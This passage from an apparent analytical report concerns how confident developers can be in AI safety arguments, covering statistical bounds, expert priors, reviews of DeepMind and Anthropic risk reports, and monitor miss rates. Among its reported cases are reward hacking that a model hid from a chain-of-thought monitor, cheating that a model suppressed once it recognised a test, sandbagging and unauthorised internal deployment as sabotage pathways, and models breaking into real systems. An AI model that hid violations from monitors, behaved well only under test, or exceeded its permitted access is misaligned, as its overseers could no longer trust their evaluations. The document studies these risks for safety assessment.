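Bounds can also be too cautious. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems, acknowledges that its bounds may lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. Much of that caution comes from the choice of formula. The certificate uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that would require about 2.3 million failure-free tests to show a failure rate below 0.001 with 99% confidence. Developers can instead use the exact binomial calculation, which requires 4,603 tests and assumes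 only that the tests are independent.

CBI's reported figure is as tight as the expert's stated beliefs allow, because some set of beliefs consistent with them comes arbitrarily close to it. The expert can therefore improve the figure only by testing more or stating more beliefs. The most helpful addition would be a second belief about a still smaller pfd, which would lower the floor, but Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at judging such extreme probabilities. Littlewood and colleagues describe choosing how much to state as a compromise between the burden of stating beliefs and the conservatism of the result.

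The dependence on the prior is a more serious problem. In the self-driving example, moving from 90% to 10% prior confidence adds about 400 million miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues reply that any Bayesian method is sensitive to the prior when failures are few or absent, and that choosing a complete distribution for convenience adds unjustified assumptions. That is a good reason to prefer CBI to a convenient distribution, but the stated belief may still be wrong, and CBI is conservative only about what the expert leaves unsaid. If the expert who claimed 99% confidence in 0.0005 should have said 90%, the claim after 50 failure-free demands would be 0.0013 instead of 0.0006.

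After 1,000 demands, the two claims would be 0.00054 and 0.00050, so the prior matters much less when the target is modest and testing is plentiful. With a target of one in a million tasks, the prior will remain the main influence on the claim for a long time. Assessors can at least repeat the calculation with less favourable beliefs and report both results. Developers can also limit what is at stake in the meantime. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a manufacturer starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation raises the worst-case prediction for the next stage.

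## Objections to numerical confidence, and qualitative alternatives

Conservative Bayesian inference asks an expert for only one or two numbers, but the expert may have no good grounds even for those. Some researchers therefore think that nobody should use a confidence figure to approve a system until someone has shown that such figures can be trusted. Graydon and Holloway (2016) make this case in the most detail in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined twelve methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related scheme that keeps disbelief separate from uncertainty, and one used a weighted average. For nine of the twelve, they found an example where the method gives an implausible answer. The other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce or adapt.

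Graydon and Holloway's main complaint is a lack of evidence. Most proposers of numerical methods had shown only that their method gives a sensible answer in one example. One of the two teams that did more tested its method on 31 master's students, whose repeat ratings differed from their earlier ones by 0.6 to 1 category on a five-category scale. The method's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much, but the team had used the same ratings to set up the method. The other team presented its method to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom then agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that the experts had no data on accuracy to go by.

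Critics also object that few people who propose these methods explain how to use the result. If a method gives 80% confidence, a regulator doesn't know whether that is enough to approve the system. The regulator may still trust the figure more than a verbal judgement with equally little evidence behind it, because the number looks precise.

### How a calculation can go wrong

In one of the twelve methods, by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng, a Bayesian network assesses a system with two known hazards. If the assessor is 90% confident that engineers have eliminated both hazards and 99.9% confident that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 89.996% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, which makes the assessor almost certain that it is incomplete, and confidence in safety fell only to 86.404%.

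If *c* is confidence in the hazard list, the published results fit the formula

confidence in safety = 0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × (1 − *c*))

An incomplete list therefore undermines the argument only 4% of the time, and confidence in safety can't fall below 86.4%, whatever the assessor thinks of the list. The 4% depends on a table of probabilities that the method's developers called "very arbitrary". The arithmetic is correct, but someone who sees only the final figure can't tell that it depends on those probabilities.

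Other methods are sensitive to how the assessor divides up the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this objection with two subclaims that have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the assessor replaces the stronger subclaim with ten narrower ones, each also at 95%, the average becomes

(10 × 95% + 50%) / 11 = 90.9%

Nothing about the system has changed, but the weak subclaim now counts for an eleventh of the total instead of half.

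Graydon and Holloway found a larger swing in the scores from a Dempster–Shafer method. They applied it to a system with 21 hazards and very poor evidence about one of them. The argument's sufficiency score was 0.765, barely lower than the 0.801 it received when the evidence about that hazard was good. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.079.

Another of their examples concerns a network that represents how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are. Two systems could have the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities, but the most severe failure might have a frequency of one in a billion in the first system and one in a thousand in the second. The expected harm would then be about a million times greater in the second system. The network gives no way to distinguish them because it doesn't record which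 frequency belongs to which severity.

Some methods fail before any calculation starts. One, for example, uses a questionnaire to decide how much to trust a hazard log. Graydon and Holloway imagine two incompetent engineers who check each other's work independently and have attended the right workshops. Their log could earn very high confidence, because a long record of incompetence counts as "information on the competency of the personnel".

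Graydon and Holloway argue that only studies of typical assessors could show that these cases are rare and that the methods usually work, as a defender might claim. They want evidence that different people get similar results from the same argument, that different acceptable arguments for one system get similar results, and that systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents. Agreement between people isn't sufficient, since a method that always reports "medium" would give everyone the same result. Verbal ratings would need the same evidence.

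### Checking the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples work because the methods apply numbers to arguments that are already unsound. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors with only 0.1% confidence in a hazard list could not judge it complete, so the assessment would stop until someone repaired the argument. If they do judge the list complete, they multiply the 90% by their confidence in that sideclaim.

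| Confidence in the hazard list | Confidence in safety, original network | Confidence in safety, multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09%, but the logic check would reject the argument |

(Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the lowest confidence as 0.01%.) This answers the hazard list example well. Multiplying may be too cautious, but the result now depends heavily on the list, as it should.

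Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about splitting subclaims is weaker. They call the example contrived and say that confidence in the smaller subclaims would be lower, just as a tenth of a test campaign justifies less confidence than the whole. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten would have to fall from 95% to about 75%. That could happen with tests but not with hazards, because an assessor who is 95% confident that ten hazards are all under control must be at least 95% confident about each one. Their own weighted average solves the problem if the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replaced, but the assessor then has to justify the weights.

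Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that one weak subclaim among many barely changes the overall confidence calculated by most methods, including theirs. With 19 subclaims at 95% and one at 60%, the plain average is still 93%. The logic check catches the weak subclaim only if somebody judges it false. If assessors accept it as true, they can notice the problem only by looking at the individual confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers this way, to find weak points, but they defend their method with worked examples rather than the experiments Graydon and Holloway had asked for.

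### Sorting the doubts that remain

Assessors can also examine an argument thoroughly without calculating an overall figure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety argument. They want assessors to search for defeaters, if necessary by building a counterargument, and to record how they resolved each one. The justification must also be indefeasible, meaning assessors are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. This is more demanding than believing that the top claim is true. The coding agent may well be safe, but if learning of a plausible fault in the evaluation's grader would change its developer's decision, the developer has to investigate the grader first.

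Some doubts remain even after a good search, and Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by the risk they pose.

| Class | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single concern exceeds the acceptable risk | The developer must eliminate or reduce it |
| Minor | A single concern is acceptable, but many together may not be | Assessors track the combined risk |
| Manageable | The combined risk of a group of minor concerns stays acceptable | The group may remain |
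| Negligible | Even many such concerns together are acceptable | They may remain |

Suppose the coding agent is allowed to cause serious harm in at most one in a million tasks, and reviewers know of 50 small gaps in its monitor. If each gap leads to harm once in 100 million tasks, each is a minor concern, but together they use up half of the limit. They are manageable if all other risks fit within the other half. With 200 such gaps, the total would be twice the limit, and the developer would have to fix some of them.

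The classes are therefore less qualitative than they look. Sorting a concern means comparing its likelihood and consequences with a limit, and the assessor must also add up the minor concerns. But Bloomfield and Rushby ask only for estimates good enough to put each concern in the right class. This is an advantage because an expert may be sure that a risk is far below the limit without knowing whether it is a hundredth or a thousandth of that limit.

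The class also depends on the rest of the system. A self-driving car's vision system may misread scenes for many reasons, each rare, and still fail too often overall. But if the car reads the frames before and after correctly, one misread frame may not matter.

At the end, the evaluators write a "sentencing statement". They declare the system adequately safe or unsafe, or the case insufficient to decide, and explain why. They also say what evidence could prove them wrong.

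### The review of DeepMind's argument

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review that took six people about four person-months. Google DeepMind had itself identified several defeaters (reasons its argument might fail), which it called important, but said the argument would hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but they found neither an estimate of those risks nor a reason for accepting them. They didn't assess confidence in the top claim, because Assurance 2.0, the method they followed, leaves that step until the defeaters have been dealt with.

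They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment. In the first, they argue that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In the second, they question the comparison between overseeing AI and overseeing employees, because AI systems can produce more work than people can review and are more likely to all fail in the same way at once. In the third, they argue that testing a model is not enough without assurance about the organisation that builds and runs it.

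The reviewers may have been too strict, since they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research. One of their counterexamples also falls short of their own definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost about $460 million through a faulty software release in 2012, less than half the financial threshold. The CrowdStrike outage does exceed it. Readers can catch this mistake only because the reviewers defined "severe" in figures.

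### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic has published several risk ratings without numerical confidence figures. It described the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage as "very low but not negligible", according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 uses the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

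The February report divides sabotage into eight pathways and grades the protections against each as weak, moderate or strong. One pathway is diffuse sandbagging, in which the model quietly does poor work on safety research. Anthropic grades the model's lack of inclination to do this as strong protection and monitoring as weak. For a model that keeps running inside the company without authorisation, the grades are moderate and weak. Readers can dispute each grade, but they can't tell from the grades how "moderate" and "weak" combine to make the risk "very low".

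METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives separate verdicts on Anthropic's reasoning and on whether each claim is true.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, consistently pursued goals | Sufficient | Agrees |
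| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |

The last claim effectively concerns the assessment's miss rate. METR was concerned that the model might recognise tests, and knew that the assessment had missed some less serious misbehaviour. The public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which METR said made it more confident in its conclusion about the overall risk.

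A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a related point about the April update. It says that current assessments aren't critical because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, "very low" mostly reflects what people believed before the tests.

METR's second review of 2026, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found a wider gap between conclusion and evidence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, and that the risk of it causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was therefore very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR, the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements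 to its tools, and the lowest answer available was "<50% chance".

Five of the employees surveyed didn't answer "<50%" at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR's more basic objection is that even a unanimous answer of "<50%" allows any probability from 0% to 50%, and surveying more employees would not narrow that range. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

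METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a risky field of research. Anthropic's rating was therefore probably right, but its report did not give enough evidence to establish it.

### What a reader can check in a verbal rating

Readers can check whether the evidence could support the rating, as METR did with the survey. They can also see whether a rating has changed, but it may stay the same even though the evidence for it has weakened. Anthropic's rating for automated research was still "low" in August, although its best task-based tests could no longer measure the newest models' limits. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, describes the rating as having "noticeably less conviction" behind it.

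A rating is harder to check if nobody has said what would prove it wrong. METR complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. A developer could address this without numbers, for example by naming a type of incident that would lead it to withdraw the rating.

When a safety argument calls a risk "very low", readers can't check the size of that risk. Suppose "very low" means a 1% chance of catastrophe per model. If a company releases ten models and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%. If "very low" means 0.01%, the chance is about 0.1%. Both readings are reasonable, but they call for very different decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because officials understood "fair chance" differently. In their example of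 the opposite mistake, managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

Even the terms for grading objections vary in meaning. In Assurance 2.0, a "significant" concern prevents acceptance until the developer deals with it. METR calls an issue "significant" if it adds meaningful uncertainty without overturning the main conclusion, and "critical" if it would overturn that conclusion.

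Some of the evidence is also private. METR dropped or downgraded several objections to the sabotage report after correspondence with Anthropic that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review of automated research, although it made no redactions.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest testing whether decision-makers understand the safety argument. Decision-makers would have to explain the argument, make predictions from it, challenge it, and say what they don't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. The tests could show whether an executive understands the reasons for a "very low" rating, but not whether the rating is correct.

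A simpler improvement would be to attach a range to each word. METR recommends that Anthropic's next survey either offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let employees enter any percentage. Developers could also attach ranges to their published ratings, for instance by reserving "very low" for risks below one in 1,000. A range implies less precision than a single figure, and reviewers could judge whether the evidence supports it.

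## Whether a measured miss rate holds in deployment

Much of the evidence in a safety argument comes from detectors tested earlier, often against an older model. Multiplying rates saves effort because the developer can measure a monitor once and reuse the figure, but this treats the miss rate as a property of the monitor alone. Critics argue that the rate also depends on the monitored system and the mix of dangerous cases, so a change in either can change the rate.

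Both sides can accept the multiplication formula, which requires both factors to describe the same population, but they disagree about reusing earlier tests. If the developer of the coding agent buys a new monitor and tests it on the old collection of dangerous actions, the comparison with the old monitor is fair because the agent hasn't changed. If the developer retrains the agent and keeps the monitor's old miss rate, the formula multiplies a rate measured on the previous agent by a factor that describes the new one.

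### The miss rate as a weighted average

Some dangerous cases are easier to catch than others. If they fall into types, the overall miss rate is

miss rate = sum over types of (that type's share of dangerous cases × miss rate for that type)

Suppose the coding agent takes 100 dangerous actions in a million tasks. Eighty are crude, such as deleting a database, and the monitor misses 5% of them. The other 20 are subtle, such as a small edit that weakens a security check, and the monitor misses 30% of those. Training then changes the agent but not the monitor.

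| Agent | Crude actions | Subtle actions | Missed actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10% |
| Most crude actions gone | 20 | 20 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 17.5% |
| All crude actions gone | 0 | 20 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 30% |
| All crude actions gone, subtle ones doubled | 0 | 40 | 0 + 12 = 12 | 30% |

If the agent stops taking crude dangerous actions and takes as many subtle ones as before, it is safer. But a developer who still used the 10% miss rate would predict 2 missed actions when the true number is 6. If the subtle actions also double, the agent takes 60% fewer dangerous actions than it did originally but does more harm, because the detector misses 12 of them instead of 10.

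Removing easy cases can't increase harm unless hard cases also become more common or the monitor gets worse at detecting some type of case. An out-of-date miss rate is therefore a more ordinary problem than an improved model that makes the whole system more dangerous. It is also likely, because developers train away the failures they notice, which are often the ones a monitor detects too.

Measuring each type separately helps only if the types are narrow enough. "Subtle actions" is a mixture, and the 30% miss rate could rise if the agent stopped making the more obvious of its subtle mistakes.

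### A simulated car at five stages of training

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in an experiment, reported in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They describe the argument for measuring a system and its monitor separately, including the large saving in tests, but call it "illusory" because the monitor's coverage depends on the system it watches.

Researchers trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved a copy at five stages of training. A separate monitor used laser measurements to track objects ahead and braked when the car was too close to one for the speed the car was going. The monitor used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. Each version of the driver faced the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 trips at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination.

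Every version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same run with the monitor, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that the braking prevented. If they had started a new run with the monitor on, a false alarm might have slowed the car early, and the original hazard might never have arisen.

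In the default traffic, with 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, extra training reduced crashes without the monitor from 0.50 to 0.29 per km, but coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57, so the miss rate rose from 24% to 43%. Multiplying the crash rate by coverage gives the rate of crashes the monitor could prevent, which fell from 0.38 to about 0.17 per km. The rate of crashes it couldn't prevent stayed at about 0.12 per km.

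The outcome was worse in heavier traffic. With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 driver crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 driver when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 per km at stage 2 to 0.174 at stage 5. An assessor who assumed coverage had not changed since stage 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

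The comparison depends on starting at stage 2. From stage 1 to stage 5, the average crash rate with the monitor fell from 0.256 to 0.174 per km, so training as a whole made the monitored car safer. Between stages 1 and 2, crashes in default traffic nearly halved with no loss of coverage. The monitor also reduced crashes at every stage, but it could not have caused any in this experiment. On a real road, a car that brakes sharply for a false alarm may be hit from behind.

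Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply elsewhere. Their car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product could, which gave them plenty of crashes to count. The experiment shows that such reversals can happen, so people making a safety argument can't simply assume that they won't. But Terrosi and colleagues say it doesn't show whether reversals are common or rare. Finding out would require repeating the training many times and comparing the results.

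Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alerts during training would worsen the loss of coverage. A recent accident at Google is relevant to a version of that question for language models.

### Training on what the monitor reads

Many monitors for language models read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

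During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the hacking itself didn't decline. Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these unmentioned hacks, so even if it caught all the others, its miss rate would have more than tripled.

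The number of silent hacks probably rose faster than their share of all hacks. If hacks increased by 26%, as the suspicious features did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while open hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who watched only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

This was a small run and no production model came from it. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that assigned rewards, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

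Easy cases disappeared in the driving experiment because the driver improved. Google's run was worse because its easy cases turned into hard ones, so the dangerous behaviour remained. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues more generally that training which punishes only the violations a monitor detects can favour the ones it misses.

A developer may not know that training is putting pressure on a model's written reasoning. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's estimates of how often written reasoning accidentally influenced the reward in training its recent models, from 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, and then found more. According to thezvi, the company thinks the exposure substantially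 damaged people's ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning. A miss rate measured on an earlier model would not have reflected that damage.

### Tests that a model recognises

The test conditions of an evaluation before release can also change how the model behaves. Models now often suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI has published a model's reasoning on an impossible coding task, in which the model considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work and whether they will detect what it has done.

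A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and an experiment at Anthropic, which thezvi also describes, shows that it can. Researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for reward. On a set of coding tasks, the trained model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the tasks as a test for cheating. It often explained in its reasoning that the evaluation called for not cheating. Before this training, presenting the tasks as a test made no significant difference to the model.

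The researchers had deliberately made this model a cheat and told it outright about the test, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary models. The before-and-after comparison is more informative because, as with the simulated car, the result didn't carry over from one stage of training to the next. An evaluator who had checked on the original snapshot that labelling the test did no harm would have been wrong about the retrained one.

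Anthropic argues that awareness of testing only partially undermines its alignment assessments. Thezvi replies that it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is in fact dangerously misaligned. That second case matters most for a miss rate, which by definition concerns dangerous models. Evidence that most models behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test may come mainly from harmless models, which have little reason to behave differently when they recognise one.

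Suppose the coding agent's evaluation misses 10% of the dangerous models that take it at face value, but half of all dangerous models would recognise it and behave well throughout. The miss rate is then

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%

If a test misses 10% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it, and half of all dangerous models recognise it and behave well, the overall miss rate is 55%. With a 20% prior probability that a model is dangerous, and 95% of safe models passing, the probability that a model is dangerous after it passes is then 12.6%, compared with 2.6% if the miss rate were 10%. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce only the 10%, because a model that recognises the test would behave well on the new questions too. A developer who measured the miss rate by building dangerous models that didn't recognise tests would have found 10%.

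Evidence from real work avoids part of this difficulty. Thezvi thinks pilot use inside the company is valuable if the company monitors it properly. But the pilot still needs a monitor with a known miss rate, so the evaluation's weakness is a reason to measure the monitor better.

### A detector that was switched off

Unlike the car's monitor and the evaluation, some of Anthropic's filters were not running, as the company disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 until April 2026, blocking classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone make biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges over the eleven months. A setting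 intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

On traffic that a detector doesn't check, its miss rate is 100%. If a share *u* of dangerous requests arrives that way, and the detector misses a share *m* of the rest, then

miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

A classifier that misses 1% of dangerous requests in testing would miss about 6% overall if 5% of them bypassed it. To keep the overall rate below 2%, the developer would have to limit bypassing to about 1% of dangerous requests. The share of dangerous requests that bypasses the classifier can differ greatly from the share of all traffic that does so. A confidence interval around the 1% doesn't account for bypassing, however many test cases were used, because every test case went through a working classifier.

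Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

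That is fairly reassuring about actual harm, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised real-world risk. But the review also depended on an imperfect detector, Sonnet 5, and reading the transcripts it flagged can't reveal the ones it missed.

The lapse did affect the safety argument. Anthropic's February report overlooked the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since changed the report's rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low". It also says that the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely. An assessor could represent this by giving *u* a range of plausible values instead of setting it to zero.

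A detector that is not running at all is easy to find by sending one planted case through each route, because a working detector would nearly always raise an alarm. Listing the routes is harder, and in February nobody had listed this one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a different kind of precaution, controls that would stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Outside reviewers can do little about the problem if they see only what the developer writes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal version of the August report, from which a reviewer could not independently check that a detector was running.

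### What it costs to keep the rate current

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the model and its monitor together after every change to the model, which they acknowledge is much more work than testing the two separately. The direct test of the coding agent takes three million tasks, so repeating it for ten new versions a year would take 30 million.

The developer could instead measure both factors again for each version, but the 370 dangerous actions needed to test the monitor would then have to come from the new version. If it takes one every 100,000 tasks, collecting 370 without provoking any would require 37 million tasks, and an agent that takes dangerous actions less often would require even more.

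The replay method from the driving experiment would reduce the work somewhat. A developer could run the new agent in a sealed environment without blocking anything, keep the logs, and run any number of monitors over them later. Timing is a separate obstacle. Thezvi notes that when Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally, the evidence comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints (versions saved earlier in training). In the driving experiment, the miss rate was 24% or 43%, depending on the checkpoint.

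Another reply is to sample live traffic and have people label it. The sample covers the current mix of cases, including types that nobody thought to stage. But dangerous cases are rare and people read slowly. Staff at Anthropic review about 50 agent transcripts a week by hand, according to thezvi, and automated monitors choose the ones that look most concerning. If staff instead read 50 random actions by the coding agent each week, and one in 10,000 were dangerous, they would find a dangerous one about every four years. Showing that a monitor misses less than 1% of dangerous actions takes about 300 of them.

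Reviewers can better estimate the miss rate by reading more of the actions that came close to raising an alarm, then correcting for the uneven sampling. This works well for dangerous actions that the monitor scores as somewhat suspicious. If the monitor gives a dangerous action the same score as a harmless one, reviewers will still find it only by chance.

Automated searches cover far more, but they also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned roughly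 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Filtering out false alarms so that people can review the rest can also discard true ones. According to thezvi, one filter in Anthropic's internal monitoring reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the true alarms. The miss rate of the whole process, including the filter and the human reviewers, can therefore be much higher than the miss rate of the initial monitor alone.

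The easiest response is to keep the old estimate and trust it less. Anthropic partly does this in the August risk report, where it counts experience with its earlier models as evidence about the new ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

One way to discount old evidence is to count each old test case as a fraction of a case. If a monitor caught all 300 dangerous actions by the previous agent, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate was 1%. Counting each action as a fifth of a case leaves the equivalent of 60, and the bound rises to about 5%. Nobody can tell from the old data whether a fifth is the right fraction.

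This kind of discount also widens the uncertainty around the old miss rate without shifting the estimate, whereas training may push the rate in a particular direction. Suppose testers measured the car monitor's 24% miss rate at stage 2 on a very large number of crashes, then cautiously counted them as only 50. The upper bound would be about 36%, still below the 43% that Terrosi and colleagues found at stage 5.

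A more cautious developer could allow for the old figure no longer applying at all. Under the conservative bound, a developer who is 90% confident that the miss rate is still at most 1% can claim only that the chance of a miss is at most 10.9%, which may be too pessimistic to use.

For the coding agent, a better compromise is to use the highest miss rate of any type of action, as with an unknown mix of dangers. That rate is 30%, for subtle actions. It is a safe figure for all four agents in the earlier table, provided that no new type has appeared and the 30% hasn't risen. For the agent before training, it would overstate the number of missed actions by a factor of three.

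## Whether different detectors miss the same cases

A developer with an up-to-date miss rate for each detector still doesn't know how often several of them will miss the same danger. Layering detectors helps a lot if their misses are independent. Two monitors that each miss 5% of the coding agent's dangerous actions would then both miss only 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of them. With a third monitor of the same quality, all three would miss only one in 8,000.

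Multiplying the two monitors' miss rates also reduces the testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that one monitor misses at most 5% of dangerous actions, we need to test it on about 60 of them with no misses. Testing directly that both monitors miss the same action at most 0.25% of the time takes about 1,200.

### How a few hard cases change the result

Let θ₁ be the chance that the first detector misses a given dangerous case, and θ₂ the chance that the second one does. Both vary from case to case. If the detectors don't influence each other, the chance that both miss a particular case is θ₁ × θ₂. Averaging over all dangerous cases gives

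joint miss rate = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

E stands for the average, so E[θ₁] and E[θ₂] are the detectors' ordinary miss rates. The covariance is, by definition, the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if the cases that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. The formula also covers a detector that always gives the same verdict on the same case, since its θ is then 0 or 1 for each case.

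Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and that each monitor misses half of those.

| | Actions | Missed by each monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Easy | 960 | 30 | about 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | about 11 (1.1%) |

When the first monitor misses an action, the second also misses it 22% of the time, so the joint miss rate is more than four times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent. Testing the monitors separately would not reveal this, because each still misses 5%.

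Adding more monitors helps less than expected, because nearly all the actions that get past two monitors are hard ones. A third monitor of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate to 0.5%, and a fourth lowers it to 0.25%, the rate that two independent monitors would achieve.

In the worst case, the two monitors miss the same actions and the joint miss rate is 5%. If one missed 5% and the other 8%, the worst case would still be 5%, because any action they both miss is one the better monitor misses. This is one of the Fréchet bounds used earlier for combining beliefs. In the best case, they never miss the same action and the rate is 0%. The true rate can therefore be up to 4.75 percentage points above the 0.25%, but at most 0.25 points below it.

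### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, an idea from 1978 in which several teams separately write the same program and the system uses the majority output. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs so easy to write.

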